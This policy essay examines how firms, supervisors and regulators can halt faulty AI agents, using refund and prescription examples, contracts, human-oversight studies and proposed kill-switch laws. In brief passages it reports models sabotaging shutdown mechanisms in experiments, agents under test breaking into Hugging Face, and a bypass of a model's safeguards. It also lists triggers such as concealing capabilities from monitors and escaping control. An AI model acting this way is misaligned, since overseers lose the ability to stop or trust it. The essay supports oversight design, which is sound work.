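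The table gives a proposed division of the duty. No AI law imposes it, and a refund agent would probably not count as high-risk in the EU.

| Party | What it is likely to know | What it can stop | When it must act first | What it must do if others do not act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User (the manager) | Complaints and the refund total | Refunds, if she has a pause button | She sees refunds without returns | Ring the start-up if the button fails |
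| Deployer (the retailer) | Payments leaving and parcels arriving | The agent's access to the payment account | Its own refunds are going wrong, whatever the cause | Ask the host to shut down the program |
| Start-up | Its own updates and the same error at several shops | The program, for one shop or for all | Its update caused the fault, or several shops are affected | Suspend refunds at a shop that has not answered a warning within 30 minutes |
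| Developer (the laboratory) | Model faults reported by many customers, and the text of requests | One task, the start-up's account or the whole model | The fault is in the model | Suspend the start-up's account if it has clear evidence of continuing serious losses and cannot reach the start-up |
| Host (the cloud firm) | Traffic and server load | The server running the program | The program is attacking other systems | Shut down the server when the retailer or start-up makes a verified request |

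The order would change if the laboratory had released a new version of its model that approved any refund when a customer claimed to be a lawyer. Dozens of unrelated firms would lose money, so the laboratory should act first by restoring the previous version. Each firm would still have to protect its own account in the meantime.

The 30-minute deadline in the table is arbitrary, and a program that spends faster needs a shorter one. Without a deadline, the start-up's staff might reasonably wait, thinking that the retailer knows its own business and has planned a weekend of generous refunds. But if they warn the retailer and get no answer, suspending the program by mistake only delays some refunds until Monday, while waiting by mistake may cost another £40,000.

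### What contracts can settle

The four firms can adopt most of this division without new legislation. The hosting contract should let the cloud firm suspend the program when the retailer or the start-up asks, and protect it from claims if it does so in good faith. The hotel's hosting contract had no such clause. In its contract with the retailer, the start-up should promise a working pause control, a telephone number that somebody answers at weekends, and prompt warning of faults found at other shops. The start-up needs the laboratory to promise similar warnings about the model, or it will have none to pass on.

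The contracts must also settle who may order a halt. Perez warns that each additional party with this power is another party an impostor could imitate, so the recipient must be able to verify who is asking and whether they may stop that part. The contracts should also say who keeps the logs and who may restart the agent.

In the EU, the provider of a high-risk system will need a written agreement with the suppliers of its models and components, covering the information and technical access it needs to comply with the AI Act. As Perez notes, the Act does not require them to plan for a halt, but they can do so in this agreement. When one firm sells another's high-risk system under its own name, the Act lets them decide by contract which of them has the provider's duties.

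A contract can move the cost of a failure without moving the duty to halt. Microsoft has promised to protect paying customers against copyright claims over its AI software's output. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise may both encourage customers to use the software and commit the company to improving it. A start-up that promised to repay every mistaken refund would have a similar reason to test its updates before a weekend.

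But a contract cannot remove duties to people who never signed it. If the agent also refuses refunds that customers are legally owed, the customers can claim from the retailer, whatever the start-up has promised. The retailer can only try to recover the money from the start-up afterwards. A firm also cannot use a contract to avoid criminal liability or a regulator's fine, and the EU's Product Liability Directive does not let a manufacturer exclude its liability to injured people by contract.

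A contractual duty to halt a process also does not give anyone the means to halt it. If the start-up promises a pause button that does not work, the retailer may win damages, but the refunds will continue until somebody finds another way to stop them.

Finally, a firm's promise to cover losses helps only if the firm can pay. A start-up with six employees may be unable to repay £40,000, let alone the losses of every shop that used its update. De Chiara and colleagues cite a 2005 model by Hay and Spier, in which making users alone liable works well if they can pay and everybody can see how much the manufacturer has invested in safety. When users cannot pay in full, making the manufacturer cover the shortfall may be desirable. By analogy, the laboratory might have to cover what the start-up cannot, at least for faults in its AI model. The retailer would do better to require the start-up to carry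 insurance against faulty updates that the laboratory never sees.

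## Giving the supervisor the means, time and authority to halt

The shoe retailer could appoint its customer-service manager as the refund agent's supervisor by email, but she would still need a working pause button and someone to cover her days off. Governments have often made the mistake of requiring human oversight of software without checking whether people can provide it.

### Policies that assume people will catch errors

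*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents. Twenty of them restrict decisions that software makes alone. Fourteen stress that officials must be free to overrule the software. Seven require "meaningful" human involvement without defining the term.

Green concludes that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies expects. An agency can satisfy the first kind by having somebody click "approve". Under the second, officials are prone to automation bias, which means they defer to a machine and may follow its bad advice or fail to act because it gave no alert. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges do overrule risk scores, but often to detain people who would have been released based on their scores.

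He also objects that a human check makes a bad system look acceptable and lets its vendor blame the official overseeing it. He would require an agency to publish evidence that its proposed oversight works before using the algorithm. A firm could test its halt procedure in the same way, by timing how long its supervisor takes to stop the process.

Green studied people who judge individual decisions, not people who stop a running process. Noticing that refunds have tripled since Friday may be easier than noticing that one refund is wrong. Human review can also reduce errors considerably and still leave many. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes a Michigan system that accused people of benefit fraud. An audit found that 93 percent of its accusations were wrong when it worked alone, and 44 percent were wrong when a person reviewed them.

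Crootof and colleagues want legislators to decide what role a human should play before requiring one. They list nine possible roles, including correcting errors, giving reasons, taking the blame, slowing a process down and preserving jobs. Stopping a system in an emergency belongs to what they call the resilience role. One person often has several roles, and these can conflict. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that an agent's user has to pursue her own task while approving the agent's steps, checking their accuracy and foreseeing their consequences. If the retailer's manager has to approve each refund, she will have little attention left for the total.

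### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can end up taking the blame, which protects the technology.

One of her main examples is the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979. Maintenance workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the cooling system, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve then jammed open, and cooling water drained away. According to Crootof and colleagues, the instruments showed the valve as closed, and none showed whether water still covered the core. The operators relied on a reading from another tank, which was full. Thinking there was too much water, they switched off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core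 melted.

Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that without "human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish accepts that the operators made things worse. But managers had known about the pipe problem for weeks and kept the reactor running, and the control room's designers had left the operators to guess the water level. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) likewise warns against "scapegoating" people for failures that are often outside their control.

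The operators at Three Mile Island had the authority and the ability to intervene, but they stopped the wrong thing because they could not see what state the plant was in. An AI supervisor with a good stop button could make the same mistake if the screen is misleading.

Blaming the operator can also leave a design fault uncorrected. In August 2017 the American destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with another vessel, killing ten sailors. The destroyer's new navigation system had let steering control pass from one station to another, and the on-screen notice was too small for the helmsmen to spot. Crootof and colleagues report that the navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the system. The navy later decided to replace the touchscreens with physical controls.

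### Why pilots land anyway

People often don't stop even when they have good instruments, clear authority and a written rule. Pilots abandon the landing and climb away ("go around") on only about 3 percent of unstable approaches. Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017) reports that about 4 percent of all approaches are unstable, so in every 10,000 approaches, pilots abandon about 12 of the roughly 400 unstable ones.

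Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, used surveys of pilots and airline managers to find out why pilots break the rule on when to abandon a landing. Pilots considered the criteria unrealistic and were barely aware of the risk of landing. Managers were largely uninvolved, and the industry had come to treat breaking the rule as normal.

The pilots have a point. Crews reported that one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, and Blajev and Curtis concede that the existing guidance may require go-arounds when the danger is very low. But they also cite a study which found that going around could have prevented 83 percent of runway excursions (aircraft running off the runway) over 16 years.

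They think automatic alerts might be the most effective remedy, because they leave less to the pilot's judgement. They also want more realistic criteria, and want managers to follow up every unstable landing without punishing the crew. The same measures would suit people who supervise AI, who are unlikely to obey a trigger they think is silly.

### How people supervise AI agents

The best measurements so far come from programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied users of its programming agent, Claude Code. New users interrupted the agent in 5 percent of turns, a turn being one stretch of work by the agent, and experienced users in about 9 percent. Experienced users also let it act without any approvals in over 40 percent of sessions, compared with roughly 20 percent for newer users. Anthropic infers that people gradually stop approving each step and start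 watching for trouble instead.

That may be true, but few of these interruptions resemble an emergency halt. The most common reason, at 32 percent, was to give the agent missing technical information or correct it. Another 17 percent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The figures show that people steer their agents, but they don't measure whether people would notice a dangerous command.

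Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) tested whether people would refuse a dangerous command. In each of 1,053 sessions with paid testers, one routine permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 percent of the time, while an automatic check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

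The testers had no projects of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. But Claude Code's real users approve 97 percent of permission requests. When the agent presents a plan for a whole task, they reject 39 percent. Some of those rejections must be matters of taste, but people seem to examine one large decision more carefully than many small ones.

The results also show that a person who approves commands out of habit adds little to an automatic check. The automatic check missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught only 6 of those. Using both would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, compared with 937 for the automatic check alone.

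Supervisors can also work hard and still miss the fault. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports on 36 people who oversaw agents. They ran tests and inspected the results, but never made the one check that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. The remedy is to decide beforehand which evidence would reveal a fault and show it to the supervisor. At the shoe retailer, that means displaying refunds paid next to parcels received.

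### Preparing the supervisor

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists what people need to intervene. They must have the authority, skill and willingness to act, understand the situation correctly, and coordinate with other supervisors. The intervention itself must be available and suit the problem. The deployer should arrange all this before starting the agent.

The rota should name a supervisor and a deputy for every hour the agent runs. A week has 168 hours, so covering one post around the clock takes more than four full-time employees, before allowing for holidays and sickness. A small firm that cannot afford this should switch the agent off at night or limit it to harmless work. The agent's access to money can expire at the end of each shift unless the next supervisor renews it, so that payments stop if nobody takes over.

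The halt control must work whatever the agent does. Perez cites an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 percent of runs to finish their task, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Most of the models were more likely to resist when that instruction was in the system prompt, which holds standing instructions that take priority over a user's messages. The tasks were artificial, but a firm can guard against such behaviour without knowing how common it is. It can give the supervisor a button that revokes the agent's access to payments, and make sure that the button works from her phone.

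A halt order needs authentication, which Perez would leave to a system separate from the agent. The impostor who changed his display name did so much damage because the agent did more than shut down, so a halt order should do nothing except halt. An order that only pauses refunds does little harm if given by mistake, so the firm can let many employees give it with an ordinary login. Deleting data, transferring control and restarting the agent should require stricter checks.

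The person who halts an agent needs protection from her employer. Perez notes that California and Connecticut prohibit developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against safety staff who report catastrophic dangers. Those laws cover only reporting, so they would not help a shop employee who stopped the agent's refunds on a busy Saturday. Her employer should promise in writing not to discipline her, cut her bonus or sue her for a halt she ordered honestly on the information she had, even if it proves unnecessary. Managers should also look into every case in which nobody halted an agent that met the conditions for a halt, as Blajev and Curtis recommend for unstable landings.

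Supervisors should rehearse halts because real ones are rare. Pilots sometimes handle go-arounds (aborted landings) badly, partly because they seldom perform them. A useful drill, suggested by Anthropic's experiment, is to slip an obviously wrong but harmless request into the agent's work and time how long the supervisor takes to stop the agent. In some drills, the supervisor should not respond, so that the deputy has to act. Some drills should end with a real halt, because a simulated one won't reveal problems such as an expired password.

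### How likely harm must be

Suppose an American ticket seller uses an agent to handle refunds. One night a stadium postpones a concert, but the agent treats it as cancelled and starts refunding 50,000 tickets at $40 each, although the tickets remain valid. If nobody intervenes, the company will lose $2 million. Stopping all refunds and sales until morning would cost $20,000 in overtime and lost business.

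The supervisor doesn't know that the agent is wrong, only that refunds are unusually high. She should halt it when

*p* × *H* > *C*,

where *p* is the probability that the agent is doing harm, *H* is the harm that a halt would avert and *C* is the cost of halting. Dividing *C* by *H* gives the lowest probability that justifies a halt, here 20,000 / 2,000,000, or 1 percent. If she thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the refunds are wrong, halting saves an expected $100,000 for $20,000.

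*H* includes only harm that a halt can still prevent. By the sixth hour, at 120 refunds a minute, the agent has paid out about $1.73 million. A halt can then save only $272,000, so the threshold rises to about 7 percent. *H* should also include losses to other people. Otherwise, a company whose agent mainly harms outsiders will halt it too late.

*C* includes any damage the halt itself does. Blajev and Curtis apply the same reasoning when they say pilots should go around only if landing is riskier. A narrower halt usually costs less. If blocking refunds for this one concert costs $500, a probability of one in 4,000 is enough to justify it. An unsure supervisor should therefore start with the narrowest halt that would stop the suspected harm.

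The formula works badly when people could be hurt, because it requires putting a price on an injury. The German judges in the leather spray case gave little weight to the cost of a recall when customers' lives were at risk. For physical dangers, a firm should write down conditions that always require a halt.

Few people can estimate a probability at three in the morning, so the firm should do it in advance for each alert. Suppose that the refund agent has a serious fault one night in 200. An alert sounds on 90 percent of those nights, and on 2 percent of normal nights. The probability of a fault when the alert sounds is

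(0.005 × 0.9) / (0.005 × 0.9 + 0.995 × 0.02) ≈ 0.18.

Only 18 percent of alerts are genuine, but that is far above the 1 percent threshold, so the supervisor should halt the agent every time. Over a year, she will halt it needlessly about seven times and correctly once or twice. An employer who judges her by results will think she panics, so she needs the written promise. The firm can reduce the harm from false alarms by blocking only the suspicious refunds.

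### What twelve minutes cost

At 120 wrong refunds a minute, the agent loses $4,800 a minute. Suppose the supervisor takes 6 minutes to detect the problem, 4 to decide what to do and 2 to carry out the halt. The loss is

120 × $40 × (6 + 4 + 2) = $57,600.

Half of this cost arises before she knows anything is wrong, so a faster alert may save more than a faster stop button. The four minutes she spends deciding cost $19,200, almost as much as closing down for the night. If a written rule for when to halt cut that time to one minute, it would save $14,400.

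An automatic cut-off can save much more. If the company rarely makes more than 50 refunds an hour at night, its program can block refunds after 120, without having to recognise which ones are wrong. The agent would reach that limit in a minute, having lost $4,800. When a concert really is cancelled, the supervisor can raise the limit.

The company can also delay each refund before it becomes final. Perez calls this deferring finality, and suggests holding a transfer before settlement, keeping a deleted file recoverable or making a message wait for release. With a ten-minute delay, a supervisor who halts the process after twelve minutes can still cancel every refund except those from the first two minutes. If the delay were fifteen minutes, the supervisor would have three minutes left to cancel them all.

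| Arrangement | Minutes of refunds lost | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor alone | 12 | $57,600 |
| Written trigger cuts deciding to 1 minute | 9 | $43,200 |
| Refunds become final after 10 minutes | 2 | $9,600 |
| Automatic cut-off after 120 refunds | 1 | $4,800 |
| Refunds become final after 15 minutes | 0 | $0 |

Delaying refunds helps only if someone can discover the fault before the money is paid. If the company first learns of the fault from customers posting about money they have received, a fifteen-minute delay also postpones the discovery by fifteen minutes and saves no money. The alert must therefore count refunds when the agent orders them, not when the money leaves the account.

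Delay can be dangerous, for example when a hospital's agent orders blood. Perez would require a delay only for actions whose potential harm justifies it, with exceptions for emergencies. Such actions may be a small share of an agent's work. Anthropic used an AI model to classify a sample of nearly a million actions by agents using Anthropic's models, and only 0.8 percent were classified as irreversible. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, so the share is probably higher for agents that send messages and move money.

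### When the machine should halt first

Software should halt an agent before calling a person when harm builds up faster than a person can respond, the warning sign is easy to measure, and a pause does little damage. The refund agent meets all three conditions. A trading program like Knight Capital's would too, if its firm could pause it without leaving customers exposed.

Anthropic uses a milder version in Claude Code. If the automatic check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent returns to asking its user for approval. The trigger is sensible, but by then the user may be approving requests out of habit. After twenty blocked actions, it would probably be better to pause the session until somebody has reviewed all of it.

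Automatic intervention can also go wrong. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing at first blamed the pilots, but according to Crootof and colleagues, investigators found a design flaw in an automated flight-control system that the training materials did not adequately explain. That system changed the aircraft's course instead of bringing it to a safe state. A program that halts an agent should only stop activity, and should show the supervisor what it has stopped and how to reverse the halt.

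When a sudden stop could hurt people, as with the agent that assigns a hospital's beds, the software should raise the alarm and leave the full halt to a person. The supervisor must still be able to halt any agent herself, because automatic checks miss things. Claude Code's check, for example, let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands.

### From the halt to the restart

The ticket seller's plan should fit on one page, in the order in which the supervisor will need it:

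1. Block refunds for the affected concert, or all refunds if the extent of the fault is unclear.
2. Cancel any refunds that are not yet final.
3. Confirm with the payment company that no more money is leaving. If it is, revoke all the agent's access, shut down its program and look for other copies.
4. Ring the deputy and the firm that supplied the agent.
5. Start the fallback service, in which staff handle urgent refunds by hand and a notice tells other customers to wait.
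6. List the tasks that the agent left unfinished, and assign each one to a person.

Before anyone repairs the agent, the company should save the agent's instructions, software version, actions and alerts, and a record of who ordered the halt and when, where the agent cannot access them. Perez also recommends that institutions keep offline copies of essential records and test whether they can restore them. Of the American proposals he examined, only the AI Kill Switch Act would require a firm to preserve a model's weights and operating data when an authority orders a stop.

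None of the forty instruments in his survey specifies who may return a halted system to service, or on what evidence. He finds a better example in Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June 2026. The government had been worried about a method of evading safeguards. Before restoring access, the company trained a filter to block that method, and the government validated the filter.

The supervisor should be able to halt the agent without asking anyone, but a second person should approve the restart, preferably somebody whose pay doesn't depend on that night's sales. Before approving it, this person should see the agent handle the postponed concert correctly in a test. If nobody has found the cause, the company should leave the faulty function switched off.

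The formula also helps the company decide when to restart the agent. Suppose that handling refunds by hand costs $1,000 an hour, while a faulty agent running at full speed loses $288,000 an hour. The company should restart it at full speed only if the chance that the fault remains is below about 0.35 percent. Limiting the agent to ten refunds a minute would reduce the loss from a fault to $24,000 an hour, so the company could restart it when that chance is below about 4 percent. The company can then raise the limit as correct refunds accumulate.

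## Deciding when a public authority may order a halt

A company has less reason to halt an agent whose errors harm other people than one whose errors lose the company money, as wrong refunds do for a ticket seller. Suppose a pharmacy chain uses an agent to process repeat prescriptions. Arthritis patients take methotrexate once a week, and taking it daily can kill them. After an update, the agent sometimes enters it as a daily dose. Each branch notices one or two odd prescriptions, and head office believes its pharmacists are catching them. The health regulator, which has reports of poisoned patients from six hospitals, asks the company to stop the agent, but the company says it will look into the matter on Monday.

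The regulator has seen a pattern that no single branch could see, and it earns nothing from the agent. A patient could ask a court to intervene, but Perez points out that this requires someone who has recognised the injury and can afford to sue. In a September 2026 letter to the US Senate, published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), a coalition argued that AI companies had not been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models, and that government should set binding safety standards. Secrecy is a reason to give officials inspection powers as well as halting powers, because they can't order a halt to something they don't know about.

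### How regulators halt aircraft and oil rigs

American agencies differ in when they need a court to order a halt. A workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close a plant, so the Secretary of Labor must ask a federal court to do it. The environmental regulator may issue its own order under the Clean Air Act, lasting up to 60 days, when going to court first is not practical. The EU's Seveso Directive on major industrial hazards requires governments to shut sites whose safety measures are seriously deficient.

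The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground aircraft without asking a court. In March 2019, a Boeing 737 Max crashed, the second of its model to do so in five months. Regulators grounded the model before anyone had established the cause of the crashes: China on 11 March, the European regulator on 12 March, and the FAA on 13 March, the last of the world's main aviation regulators to act. The FAA's order took effect at once for American airlines and in American airspace, though aircraft already in the air could fly on to their next planned landing.

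The order set no date for the aircraft's return. In November 2020 the FAA lifted it and issued a directive listing the corrections each aircraft needed before it could fly again. Boeing had to change the software, pilots needed new training, and regulators had to review the result. The return did not depend on the accident investigators finishing their work. In 2013 the FAA had similarly grounded the Boeing 787 after two battery incidents until operators modified the battery system by an approved method. By the same reasoning, the health regulator could stop the prescription agent before anyone knew why it misread "weekly", and let it return once someone had shown that it no longer misread the word.

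The FAA's power to ground aircraft did not ensure that it would act quickly, and no regulator grounded the 737 Max after the first crash. Regulators can also halt too much. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, the Department of the Interior ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico. In *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar*, a federal judge blocked this "blanket moratorium, with no parameters" because the department had assumed that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed.

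The department withdrew the moratorium and issued another with the same effect. The judge held the department in contempt and awarded the drilling companies more than $500,000 in legal fees, but an appeals court reversed that decision because the injunction had barred only the original moratorium. A company that wins in court can therefore face a new order the next week. Meanwhile, rigs left the Gulf, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. Perez cites an article estimating that about 60,000 jobs were lost, though some drilling would presumably have stopped after such a disaster anyway.

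The two halts differ in how much the machines had in common. Every 737 Max had the same flight-control system, so two crashes were good evidence about the rest of the fleet, whereas the rigs had different designs, owners and crews. Copies of an AI agent are like the aircraft, because a faulty update has the same fault wherever it runs. But law firms may also use the model behind the prescription agent to draft letters. An order should cover all the systems that share the fault and no others. Here that means every pharmacy that has the update, and the law firms only if the fault lies in the model.

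### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

The clearest case of a government halting AI models already in use began on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which had some safeguards lifted and was available only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. In Fable 5, filters sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

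On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable down, according to an Axios headline that Perez cites. Anthropic removed the models for everyone because, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes it, the company "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

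The government called the order an export control and cited national-security authorities, but it published neither the order nor its precise legal basis. Ten days earlier, the President had signed an executive order on AI stating that nothing in the relevant section authorised mandatory licensing of new models. The Center for American Progress sees a stark contradiction between the two and describes the government's steps that spring and summer as a de facto licensing regime. The contradiction is more political than legal, because a section that grants no new power leaves powers under other laws intact. But an export law is a poor tool for stopping a dangerous model, because it governs who receives a technology and would not obviously have let officials stop Americans from using the same model.

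The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The bypass let the model find security flaws and show how to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models could do similar things, and that nobody had shown any harm. The government disclosed no specific finding in response, so outsiders cannot judge who was right. If other models were as capable, removing these two models protected very little. Anthropic accepted that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

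The government had loosened its restrictions on Mythos by 26 June, and Fable was available worldwide again on 1 July, after Anthropic trained a filter to block the bypass. As with the 737 Max, the company fixed a specific fault and regained permission in stages. But airlines could read the FAA's conditions, while a hospital whose agent ran on Fable could not have known whether to prepare for three days without it or three months.

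Governments can also get companies to comply without issuing an order. That same month the government asked OpenAI to delay its GPT-5.6 model, and OpenAI did so under protest, although the request rested on voluntary agreements. A company that complies with such a request has no order to challenge in court.

### Powers already in force

The EU's AI Act gives national authorities a more orderly procedure. Under article 79, if an authority finds that a risky system breaches the Act, it must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall it. The authority sets the deadline, which cannot exceed 15 working days. If the company does too little, the authority can ban the system from its national market. If other member states dispute the ban, the European Commission decides whether it was justified.

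Article 82 covers high-risk systems that meet every requirement but are still dangerous. A provider's duty to withdraw a system may not cover these cases. Article 80 lets an authority re-examine a system that its provider has declared not to be high-risk, and article 83 deals with faults such as missing documents or safety markings. These powers apply now, but the Digital Omnibus postponed most of the requirements they depend on. Until December 2027, authorities will probably use article 79 mainly against practices that the Act bans. If the prescription agent counts as a medical device, older law already lets authorities withdraw it.

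Most agents run on general-purpose models. Under article 93, the Commission may request that the developer of such a model reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Vietnam's power to require a suspension and Korea's emergency shutdown power are also in force. Korea lets firms refuse if they have good cause, which protects them from careless officials, but the system may keep running while the two sides argue.

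American regulators have used older powers to halt some AI systems. In October 2023, California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless taxis after one dragged a pedestrian. In 2024, the Federal Trade Commission obtained a court order barring the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its shops for five years. The order also required Rite Aid to delete models derived from its customers' images. Perez notes that outsiders can hardly check such a deletion, because models are easy to copy, so the order relies on the company's sworn statement.

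### The AI Kill Switch Act

Under S.B. 1047, the Californian shutdown bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, the state's attorney general would have had to ask a court for an injunction. Newsom has since changed course and signed an executive order calling for an expert panel on new safety measures (Chen, 2026, *California governor wants to implement a kill switch for frontier AI models*). The order, N-9-26, gave state agencies until 16 November to make recommendations. Recommendations do not give any official the power to order a halt, so the legislature would probably have to create it.

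The most detailed proposal in Congress for halting running AI systems is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced as H.R. 9917 on 23 July. The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, according to Lieu's office (*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*, 2026).

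The bill covers a company that runs an AI system, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The system must have taken more than $100 million of computing power to develop. Such a company would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, end all users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down.

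The Secretary could order any of these measures after an incident of one of four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It escapes control, which includes pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

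Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, criticise lawmakers for wanting kill switches while leaving it dangerously unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. The bill is clear about who decides and fairly clear about what that person may order, but much less clear about when they may order it. Under a literal reading of the bill, a shopping agent that collects loyalty points instead of finding the lowest price has escaped control, and the Secretary could order a proportionate response.

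The definition may also be too narrow. It excludes incidents during structured testing, and OpenAI's agents were under test when they broke into Hugging Face, a few days before Lieu introduced the bill. The government could argue that the agents were no longer under test once they escaped, and OpenAI could argue that they still were. The bill also would not have authorised the June order against Anthropic, since nobody had shown that Fable 5 had pursued a goal of its own or caused any harm.

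A company would have to obey the order even while contesting it. It could petition the Secretary within 48 hours, but the petition would fail if the Secretary did not answer within five days. The company would also have 60 days to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the court's decision. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating data, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The government would then have to verify compliance itself.

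A company that disobeyed an order would be fined up to $20 million a day. That would deter a company that earns $500 million a year, about $1.4 million a day, from its model. But a company earning more than $7.3 billion a year takes in over $20 million a day, so paying the fine could be cheaper than obeying. The government could still ask a court to enforce the order, but that would take time.

The bill also contains little about companies that only rent out servers. If a business runs a downloaded model on rented machines, the cloud firm could stop the model, but the bill probably does not cover that firm. Perez proposes an emergency power to order halts at the infrastructure level, which would apply directly to cloud firms.

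### The later bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three other bills that would give a new Commerce Department regulator the power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, while most of its other measures would take 18 months to begin.

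The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original July version, which aimed at uniform national rules. Under that version, licensed outside experts would assess the largest developers. An expert who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have had to tell the Secretary within 72 hours, so that the Secretary could consider an emergency order, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Three days is a long time for an imminent risk, but the July text did recognise some dangers early. Three of its four definitions of a critical safety incident required no actual harm, according to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*.

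*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that a draft Anthropic bill leaked in October was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might even have made it harder to stop a dangerous release. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling for evaluators inside AI laboratories and a government power to block risky training. That power would apply before a model is finished, so it would not help the health regulator stop an agent that is already filling prescriptions.

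| Law or proposal | When an authority may act | What it may do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, articles 79 to 83 | A system breaches the Act, or a high-risk system is dangerous despite complying | Require correction, withdrawal or recall, or ban the system nationally | In force, though most high-risk requirements are postponed |
| EU AI Act, article 93 | A general-purpose model's developer breaches its duties, or the model poses a serious systemic risk | Request mitigation, restriction, withdrawal or recall | In force |
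| Korea's emergency shutdown | An agency requests it | Stop the service, unless the firm has good cause to refuse | In force |
| Vietnam's AI law | A serious incident occurs | Require suspension | In force |
| California's S.B. 1047 | A developer breaches the law | Ask a court for an injunction | Vetoed in 2024 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | One of the four kinds of incident has occurred | Order anything from suspending an account to a full shutdown | Introduced, not law |
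| MONITOR Act | A company wants to release an advanced model | Refuse approval | Introduced, not law |
| FRONTIER Act | A model is dangerous | Block it | Revised, not law |
| SAFE AI Act | A model fails government standards, or there is an emergency | Block release or order a halt | Discussion draft |
| Amodei's plan | Training is too risky | Block the training | Proposal, not a bill |

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any federal bills it has not passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

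### Abuse, error and attack

A government could use a halting power to punish a company it dislikes or to help that company's competitor. Such a motive would be hard to detect when the public sees neither the order nor the evidence, as happened with the June order. Some evidence has to stay secret, because publishing a method of bypassing safeguards would help people use it. But a court can read secret evidence, and the government can publish the order, its legal basis and a summary of the danger. The Kill Switch Act would require a report to Congress after each order, but it sets no deadline.

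Officials can also make honest mistakes, and a mistaken halt does serious harm when hospitals and payment systems depend on the model. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the same concern for businesses. When drafting rules under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and whether users could move to a backup system. But for an emergency order, the bill requires only that the action be proportionate to the incident. The bill should also require the Secretary to weigh the harm the halt would do.

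Narrow orders reduce the damage from abuse and error, since an official who suspends one account by mistake hurts only one customer. However, companies need technical preparation to carry them out, which Anthropic lacked in June. A law that lets officials suspend a particular use should therefore require companies to build the tools to do so beforehand.

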